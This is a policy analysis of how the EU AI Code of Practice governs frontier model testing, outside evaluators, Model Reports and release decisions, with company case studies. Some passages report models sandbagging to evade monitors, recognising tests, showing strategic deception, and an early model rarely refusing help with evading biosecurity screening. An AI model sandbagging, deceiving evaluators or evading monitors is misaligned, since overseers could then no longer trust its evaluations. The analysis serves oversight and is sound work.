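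Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2, could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Neither finding is evidence that a model sandbagged in a real safety evaluation, but they make low scores harder to trust than high ones, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, whereas a failure would have been much weaker evidence that the model was harmless.

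The evaluations must cover the safeguards as well, including under attack by people who are trying to get round them. The company needs both sets of results for the next step, in which it models the path from the model to the harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. A simple version for the electricity scenario would be:

P = 1 − (1 − b × s)^n

Here n is the number of criminal groups that try in a year, b is the chance that a group gets past the safeguards, and s is the chance that it then carries out an attack it could not have managed without the model. P is the probability of at least one such attack in a year. With invented values of n = 50, b = 2% and s = 10%, P is about 9.5%. If b is 10% instead, P rises to about 39%. A capability test like AISI's informs only s, so a company that relies on it alone is still guessing at n and b.

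The Code lets a signatory express its risk estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable because nobody has good data on how many criminal groups would try to cause harm with a model, but it also lets a company comply with an estimate that no outsider could show to be wrong.

Finally, the company compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical cyber threshold of its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes that threshold much as it describes Tier 3 for cyber offence, the top tier in its legal framework. If GPT-6 Astra has also reached Tier 3, OpenAI now has to add a fourth tier.

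A risk that reaches a high tier can still be acceptable, because the company can take its safeguards into account if it leaves a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains an example of such a margin. Anthropic set its cyber safeguards to block more than strictly necessary, as a temporary protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), while it works on reducing false alarms.

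### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment, which takes place before release. To qualify, evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure.

An evaluator counts as "independent" only if it has no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A fee for one project presumably does not amount to financial dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from a single developer would have trouble meeting the definition. Only a few organisations can test frontier models well, and the developers are natural customers for all of them, so the AI Office may have to decide how much paid work for a developer is compatible with independence.

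The evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources, on the same terms as the company's own testers:

- Access can include the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), its raw outputs and its internal calculations. It can also include the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing.
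- Information can include earlier test results, relevant training data and the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- Time must be enough to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- Resources include enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that would make a model look less capable than it is.

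The wording gives developers considerable discretion. They must provide most of the deeper kinds of access only "as appropriate", and the 20 days are an example. A developer that gave its evaluators two weeks and ordinary access to the finished product would not automatically break the Code, but would have to argue that this was adequate. Developers also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

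The evaluators have no veto. They test and report, and the company decides.

Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where there is one, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing confidential user data, and not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These protections matter to researchers whose findings embarrass a company, because that company controls their access to its next model.

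### The two exceptions

A developer may go without outside evaluators before release if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that goes without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Large companies will find this exception hard to use because they already work with evaluators. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help.

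The other exception, which is likely to matter more, is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

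The new model must then satisfy three conditions for the risk in question. It must not introduce any materially different scenario of harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability concerned, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could make it materially more dangerous.

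Since the test applies to each risk separately, a model could qualify for the exception on one risk and not on another. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 equals or beats its two predecessors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, on every cyber evaluation in the system card. Unless the gains are trivial, Opus 5.5 would not qualify on cyber offence with either model as the reference. On chemical and biological risks, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic might be able to argue for the exception there. These examples are only illustrations, and Anthropic does not claim the exception in the card's summary of its results.

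The Code seems to implicitly prevent a developer from comparing each model with the last and letting small increases in risk add up over several releases. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside testing arguably has not. The rule for older models is looser because many of them were never assessed under the Code. But frontier models have improved so much since mid-2025 that the older ones are useful as references mainly for small or cheap models.

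### What evaluators say about their access in 2026

The most detailed public account is the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing biological catastrophes. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November, SecureBio received updated versions that were candidates for release. It sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

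SecureBio had 15 working days with a leading developer's newest model, from first access to final report, counting the first and last days. Only six of those came after the updated versions arrived. SecureBio had already assessed GPT-6 Astra, so it did not have to start from nothing, and the Code lets the time vary with the novelty of the method. But 15 days is still less than the 20 business days in the Code's example, which is the only figure the Code gives for any measure of access.

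The kind of access was much better. SecureBio tested one version with OpenAI's biological classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full safeguards that customers would get. This made it possible to see which layer of protection was effective.

An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in a comparable test. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway. But if somebody had found a way past the classifiers, the early model itself would rarely have refused.

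This episode is a good argument for outside testing with the safeguards off. It also shows why benchmark scores are not enough to justify the "similarly safe or safer" exception. SecureBio found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities, so a developer looking only at capability scores could have concluded that nothing important had changed.

AISI had comparable access for its cyber tests. Engadget reports that the OpenAI models AISI tested lacked the guardrails of the public versions. AISI still said that its results were only a lower bound on what the models can do, and that their real abilities probably go further. The Code's rule on elicitation aims to draw out a model's full ability, but even a well-funded state institute testing models without those guardrails does not claim to have done so.

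Developers probably treat SecureBio and AISI better than most outside evaluators. Outside testers have often had only limited access, and those with the least access may also be the least free to complain. Neither SecureBio nor AISI presents its work as testing under the EU Code. AISI is a British body and would have had its own reasons to run these tests without the Code.

### How reporting changed between 2025 and 2026

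System cards from before and after the Code show which practices are new. OpenAI published its card for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, also covers a smaller model, Sol. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's biology tests at length. The comparison also includes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5. The table combines the cards with what evaluators published about their own work.

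| | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks tested | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, autonomy, misalignment | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Chemical and biological, cyber, AI research, misalignment, influence campaigns |
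| Outside evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Apollo Research, US and UK government institutes | Sequitur Research; also SecureBio, by its own account | External testers on AI research, unnamed in the summary of that result |
| Length and kind of access | METR called its testing time relatively short | Apollo tested an early version | SecureBio had 15 working days and several versions | No length in the executive summary |
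| Safeguards off? | Yes, in biology tests | Yes, helpful-only versions | Yes, in SecureBio's tests | Yes, including a helpful-only version for influence campaigns |
| How the company states uncertainty | Below the High threshold, but close to it in biology | Could not rule out a need for stricter safeguards, so applied them | Reports more signs that the model recognises tests | "No indication" of novel offensive cyber abilities |
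| Probability of harm or capability? | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Mostly capability; catastrophic risk from misalignment rated "low" |

The Code requires outside evaluators and tests with the safeguards off, but both companies were already reporting these before the final version came out. Companies had also voluntarily committed to external evaluation at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Code could still have influenced the 2025 cards, since a first draft that included outside testing had been public since November 2024. But the companies had enough other reasons to explain these practices without EU law.

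In both years, OpenAI's system card sorts dangerous capabilities into the three tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, not the Code's four named risks. The Code's list has visibly shaped only OpenAI's legal framework. AI self-improvement is one of the three tracked categories, whereas the Code treats it as a possible source of loss of control. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement, which OpenAI reported under the Preparedness Framework.

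Testing for deception has grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) devotes about 50 pages to alignment and to whether humans can still monitor the model. It includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. This fits the Code's duty to minimise deception during evaluations. But a company whose models increasingly recognise when they are being tested would need such work to interpret its own results, whatever the law required.

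Some of the new biology tests also fit the Code well. Turner recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to predict the outcome of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model could not have seen the answers in training, and the Code gives keeping test data out of training as an example of sound method. Another test measures whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology, because this ability might lead to dangers that are hard to anticipate. The Code's open-ended testing has a similar purpose. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, and 21 experiments are too few to detect small differences.

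Anthropic's influence-campaign test clearly corresponds to the Code's category of harmful manipulation, and a later section discusses whether the Code led to the test. The card also cites the company's Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. This links the card directly to legal duties, although Anthropic originally wrote the framework for California.

The clearest change in how a company states risk is in Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations. The Opus 5.5 card kept that rating. Anthropic now appears to publish the kind of estimate that the Code requires, because the rating gives a rough probability ("low") and a severity ("catastrophic"), and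 the Code accepts estimates in words. However, Anthropic bases the rating on its August Risk Report, which it produces under its voluntary policy, and the cards do not show whether the Code also played a part.

For biological weapons, Anthropic still reports capability, but with more open doubt than its thresholds suggest. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either. Anthropic did not say how likely it thought these judgements were to be wrong, or how much harm would follow if they were.

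Even a single company can be inconsistent about naming its evaluators. Anthropic names METR as a tester of AI research abilities in its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and names AISI as the outside tester of Opus 5's cyber abilities in July, but the summary of the Opus 5.5 card mentions only "external testing". The Code requires companies to explain their choice of evaluators to the AI Office, but not to the public.

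### Testing by and for the AI Office

The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code listed the AI Office, alongside outside evaluators, as a body that could test systemic-risk models before release. In the final text, the developer chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office reads the results. The AI Office can ask for more samples of a model's test outputs, so it does not have to rely on the developer's summary.

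Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can still evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the other enforcement powers (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

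The AI Office holds these powers in reserve. They do not provide for routine testing of each model before release, and developers do not need the office's approval to release one. Their main effect on everyday testing may be indirect, because a company that reports low scores on a dangerous capability now has to consider that the regulator's own experts could repeat the test with better elicitation and get a different result.

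## Model Reports for the regulator and system cards for the public

Each signatory to the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how it assessed the model's risks and why it decided to release the model, so the Office can judge the release without running its own tests. Developers also publish system cards, which Google and xAI often call model cards, containing some of the same information. The Code specifies the contents and deadlines of a Model Report in detail but leaves the public documents largely up to the companies.

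### What a Model Report contains

Commitment 7 of the Code sets out the requirements for Model Reports (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Each report must describe the model's architecture, its training method and data, what it can do and tends to do, and how it differs from the company's other models. The developer must also list the versions on the market and explain how people use them, including any use to build, test or supervise other models.

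The developer must also supply a model specification, which states how it wants the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Some developers already wrote such documents. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and treats the Code as formalising the practice.

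The developer must then justify proceeding with a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relies on filters to block requests for help with cyberattacks might list the discovery of a reliable way to bypass them, which would make such a discovery hard to dismiss later. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to document such conditions, in words so close to the Code's that it probably had the Model Report in mind.

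The longest part is the record of the risk assessment. The developer must include its estimate of each risk, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It must report all test results that bear on the risks, along with the methods and any human baselines. For each relevant evaluation, it must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An expert reading these may see within minutes that a score is low because a tool broke or a grader was too strict. Random sampling prevents the developer from choosing only favorable examples.

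The record also covers the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. The developer must attach or link to any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication.

The last required item is information that matters beyond the model being reported. The Code's examples include a new way to improve models, an architecture that makes training much more efficient, written reasoning that humans find harder to read, and a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites. A regulator whose main threshold is an amount of computation would want to hear about the last of these early.

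A smaller company may include less detail in its report. A developer may write one report for several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. The developer must also keep fuller documentation to support the report for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request.

### Deadlines and updates

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape, but need not include the test results.

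Suppose that an imaginary developer releases a model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027, and later gives it a new tool that lets it run code unattended for days. Leaving public holidays aside, the timetable would be:

| Date | What happens | What the developer owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The model goes on the market | The full Model Report, or an interim one |
| 22 March | 15 business days have passed | The full report, if the developer took the extra time |
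| 4 June | The developer finishes a new risk assessment for the tool and confirms an updated report | Nothing yet |
| 7 June | Customers get the tool | Nothing more, since the assessment and update came first |
| 11 June | Five business days have passed since the update | Access to the updated report |
| 11 December | Six months have passed since the AI Office received the update | Another update, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |

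If the developer used the whole delay, customers would have the model for three weeks before the regulator saw the test results. The Code allows the same delay for updates.

The new tool triggers an update because it materially changes what the model can do. More training, more computing power per answer, or a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one could also trigger an update. So could better test methods, if they suggest that the original assessment was wrong. When the developer causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For events outside its control, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time".

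The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. In the example, a successor planned for 5 January 2028 would make the December update unnecessary.

### What reaches the public

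Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it sets no deadline for doing so. The summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The signatory can remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

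CSET (2025) regretted this part of the Code because such limited disclosure makes it much harder for outsiders to examine what companies do. The argument for confidentiality is that a developer can be franker with a regulator than with the public. It can describe exactly how testers bypassed a safeguard without showing attackers how to do the same. That is a good reason to withhold some test transcripts, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of an evaluator or the conditions under which a safety argument would fail.

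The Code allows companies to publish more than it requires, and a signatory may deliver its Model Report through a publicly accessible link. The Act also entitles companies that build on a model to some technical information about it. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI offers customers a form for requesting model documentation, while its system cards and summaries of training content are public.

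### Google before the duties began

Google is a useful case because it published a safety document late, shortly before the EU duties began, and has released many models since. In late March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

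When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson said the company would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the next detailed technical report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available.

If the Code had applied then, Google probably could not have made the regulator wait this long for a Model Report. The report is due when a model first goes on the market, and a preview that customers can use through an API would probably count as being on the market. The public might still have waited just as long for a summary, since the Code sets no deadline for publishing one.

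Other companies were also publishing little that spring. Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 similar in length and detail to Google's, and OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. By July, Google's reporting had improved. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about testing their flagship models for dangerous abilities. On biological and chemical risks, it rated Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found nothing from DeepSeek on R1.

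Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day before the EU duties started to apply. If Google had placed the model on the market by then, it has until August 2027 to make the model comply. The extra time matters because Google later disclosed that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached its threshold for help with CBRN weapons, though further analysis convinced it that the model had not. The date alone is not evidence that Google timed the release to avoid the rules.

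### The Gemini 3 Pro report beside the Code's list

Google published much more about its next main model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 25 pages long and came out in November, the same month as the model card. Google presents it as an application of its own voluntary framework and does not mention the EU or the Code.

Even so, some of the wording comes from the Code. Google considers the "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models, a phrase that recurs throughout the Code. It also refers once to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", although it otherwise writes about "severe" risks. The best explanation is that the staff who wrote the public report were also working on documents for the AI Office, or were at least consulting the Code.

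The table compares the public report with the required contents of a Model Report. Google may have given the AI Office everything the public report leaves out, so a gap in the last column does not necessarily mean that Google breached the Code.

| Required in a Model Report | What Google published in the framework report | What is absent or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | How it trained the model's written reasoning | Architecture, versions and expected uses |
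| Intended behaviour | Examples of cyber requests that the model should answer | Order of priority among instructions; system prompt |
| Why the risks are acceptable | The model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, with a safety margin for uncertainty | Size of the margin; conditions under which the argument would fail |
| How the company decided | Approval through "internal decision making processes" | Who approved the release |
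| Risk modelling and estimates | The main routes to harm in each area | Estimates of probability and severity |
| Test results | Scores, methods and, for some tests, the number of attempts | Random samples from each evaluation |
| Safeguards | Kinds of filters and training, and attempts to break them | How often they fail |
| Security | Kinds of protection for the model's parameters | Which attackers they should stop |
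| Next six months | Nothing | Development plans and expected new abilities |
| Outside evaluators | Summaries of their findings | Most names, full reports, length of access |
| Risk landscape | Checks on whether humans can read the model's reasoning | Anything on scaling, architecture or distributed training, if there was news to report |

Some of the missing description may be in the separate *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers the kinds of training data. Google was fairly open about its tests but said little about how it used the results to reach a decision.

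In its cyber tests, for example, Google used 12 hard hacking challenges, of which Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the "alert threshold", the point at which a model may be approaching a critical level. Google still concluded that the model was below that level, because it could not complete any of 13 new and more realistic attacks from start to finish.

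The conclusion depends heavily on the new test, for which Google published only preliminary results. Google counts a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. If it did the same for the new attacks, and the attempts were independent, an attack that the model could complete 4% of the time would still have gone unsolved about 5% of the time (0.96^75 ≈ 0.05). Thirteen failures are therefore good evidence that the model seldom completes such attacks, but they don't show how close it came. A model that fails after completing four of five stages is more worrying than one that fails at the first, and the random samples in a Model Report could show the AI Office how far Gemini 3 Pro got.

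A reader who has only the public report can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached Google's old alert threshold for CBRN, because Google changed its framework. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the threshold under the old version. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new version, even though it scored significantly better on a set of biology tests. There was no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Google says the new version measures additional real-world harm more directly, instead of focusing mainly on what the model can do, which is a sensible aim.

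Google did publish some unflattering results. After adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), it reported a study with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, the chatbot changed views and behaviour more than the flashcards did, though Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside evaluators also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model, which passed one of four stealth tests, was not good enough at acting unnoticed.

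Readers can't check much of this with the evaluators, because Google names hardly any of them. An exception is Panoplia Laboratories, which used an earlier Gemini model in a laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices with biological work. thezvi complained that he couldn't verify that the other testers were reputable, and pointed out that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts at release. The evaluators had also tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, so their results apply to the released model only if Google is right that its abilities had not materially changed.

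Samadi makes a more general criticism in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including this report. Samadi argues that readers have only a summary of the company's judgement when they cannot follow the argument from a measurement to a safety claim and then to the remaining risk. Samadi published the piece on a personal website and it carries no special authority, but it describes the gaps in the table well.

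### How Google documents its newer models

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one full report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has published cards for its later models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, several smaller Flash models from May to September, and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October.

These are the dates on which Google published or last updated each card, so they don't show how soon after release the card first appeared. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card seems to have appeared without delay, since it is dated 2 September, the same day as the launch that Android Authority covered. The timing is less clear for Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), almost two weeks before the date on the card. Google may have published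 the card late, revised one that was already public, or waited for wider access, since it initially restricted who could use the model.

The newer cards depend on earlier documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* covers frontier safety by pointing to the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* covers limitations by directing readers to the card for 3.6. The safety assessment in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* starts from an evaluation of 3.7 Flash, a model about three weeks older.

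Cross-references save work, and the Code lets signatories reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But Google promoted 3.8 Flash for long tasks and cybersecurity, and offers members of a restricted programme a special version for finding and fixing software flaws. An expert quoted by Fortune in 2025 had warned about this kind of case, because a fine-tuned version can behave very differently from the original model. If the new version is materially better at finding flaws, Google could not treat it as similarly safe on cyber offence without further argument. Any such argument would be in a Model Report, which the public can't read.

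### Whether the public now learns more

Google's public reporting on safety tests grew after August 2025. The company had previously left a flagship model without a card for at least nine days, but it then published a 25-page report in the same month as a model's card. Since then, it has published cards more often but written less about each model.

xAI also changed how it reports. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorted risks into two categories, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, keeps those two and adds separate assessments of CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, so its headings now include all four of the Code's named risks. This may reflect better organisation more than additional testing.

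This growth is in safety testing, not openness in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, also scores what developers disclose about topics such as training data and computing power. A company can publish more safety tests while disclosing less about these other topics. The Future of Life Institute's comparisons don't show a trend either, because the July 2025 comparison covers published tests and the November one covers company policies.

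On one reading, the EU rules mainly create detail for the regulator. The Code's text supports this, since it requires a Model Report to include much that Google left out of its public report, and its duty to publish is weak. The Code also covers models that a company's own policy might not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's September 2025 framework promised information to governments when a model reached a critical capability level. Gemini 3 Pro reached none, so that policy did not require Google to tell any government about it. The Code requires a Model Report for every systemic-risk model, however safe the developer thinks it is. Google may not have delivered a complete one in November 2025, when the AI Office was still giving signatories leeway.

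On the other reading, the rules also lead companies to publish more. A company that has to write hundreds of answers for a regulator can publish some of them with little extra work, and Google's report uses phrases from the Code, which suggests that something like this happened. The report also came out several weeks before California's law took effect, so the California law is a less obvious cause than it would be for documents from 2026.

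But in April 2025, before the Code was final, Google had already promised a fuller report for each model family, and its one full report for Gemini 3 Pro, followed by shorter cards, roughly matches that promise. Meta's case also weakens this reading. Meta refused to sign the Code, yet the documents that Samadi examined include a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark, its 2026 model. A year earlier, Meta had published only a short card for Llama 4. EU law could still have played a part, because the Act binds Meta, but the Code's summary requirement could not have obliged Meta to publish anything.

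The evidence better supports the first reading as an account of what the rules require, though nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can confirm how much detail the regulator has received. The second reading has one good example behind it, but there are several competing explanations.

The most direct way to tell the two readings apart would be to compare a redacted Model Report with the system card for the same model. If the AI Office won't release one, it could publish how many Model Reports it has received from each signatory, for how many of those models the company also published a summary, and how often companies relied on the "similarly safe or safer" exception. If public documents become less detailed mainly where that exception applies, companies are probably treating the Code's minimum as their standard for publication. If signatories keep publishing full assessments for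 models that qualify for the exception, and companies outside the Code do not publish full assessments, the second reading would look much stronger.

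## Release decisions and availability in the EU

A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a systemic-risk model in the EU, but signatories to the Code have promised to hold back any model whose risks they find unacceptable. A signatory's reports are also due when the model first goes on the EU market, so a company that is not ready has a reason to launch elsewhere first. Either rule could delay or prevent a European launch. Several developers restricted, delayed or cancelled releases in 2026, but almost all gave reasons unrelated to Europe.

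### How the Code could change a release

Under Measure 4.2, the company judges whether a model's risks are acceptable. Most large developers already had a procedure for release decisions. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, which then went to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the leadership decided on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee could reverse the decision. Both procedures come from policies the companies wrote before the final Code.

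xAI's policy of August 2025 is harder to reconcile with Measure 4.2. It does not define how the company reaches a release decision, and it argues that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Measure 4.2 has no such balancing test, so xAI would need a firmer rule in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

A company can stage access to a model instead of releasing it fully or not at all. Staged access is one of eight example safeguards in Measure 5.1 of the Code. The company can limit the model to vetted users, let in more people as monitoring shows how they use it, or hold back the downloadable parameters at first. The Code also lists the release strategy and the number of users among the possible sources of risk.

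In the invented electricity example from the discussion of evaluations, the probability of at least one attack in a year was about 9.5% with 50 criminal groups trying. If vetting customers keeps out all but five of the groups, the probability falls to about 1% (1 − 0.998^5, where 0.998 is each group's chance of failing), even though the model is just as capable. This assumes that the other 45 groups cannot steal a customer's account or the model itself. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot vet its users in this way or recall the copies.

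The reporting deadlines are less of an obstacle to release than they look. The Code lets a signatory deliver most of a Model Report three weeks late, and the European Commission says that in the first year the AI Office offered to work with signatories so that models could reach the EU "without delay". Outside testing is probably the slowest step, but a developer would normally finish it before launching anywhere, so it would tend to delay a launch worldwide. A delay only in the EU would be better evidence of a problem with EU law, though not necessarily with the AI Act.

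### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves long before customers can. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A company can also choose never to sell its best model and use it to help build the next one instead. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such models.

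The argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside the company that developed them rests mostly on the Act's wording. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. It applies to systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

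Pistillo finds this unpersuasive. Engineers can do little with a bare model, so they connect it to code, computing power and other tools to form a system. If people in the EU then use that system for the company's work, the company has arguably put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that, perversely, the narrower reading could mean the Act covers in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

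Recital 97 also contains the exemption for inessential in-house processes that do not affect people's rights. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that systemic-risk models do not qualify for it. On that reading, if OpenAI's staff in Dublin began using an unreleased systemic-risk model in a coding tool, OpenAI would have to give the AI Office a Model Report then, perhaps months before the public launch. If only staff in San Francisco used it, the argument for requiring a report would be weaker, because the definition of putting into service refers to use in the EU. The Commission's later FAQ does not repeat the exclusion of systemic-risk models, so companies cannot be sure that the Commission will enforce it.

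A developer might also claim the exception in Article 2(6) for models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction based on the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception under controlled conditions would probably qualify, but a model that improves the training of the company's next product would not.

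Pistillo admits the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity can end up in a product. Still, a general-purpose model that a company plans to sell is not developed solely for science, so the exception should rarely cover a frontier developer's main model.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption covers work on the model, such as training it, but not the company's later use of the finished model as a tool. Pistillo finds it unclear which stages of training and testing are exempt.

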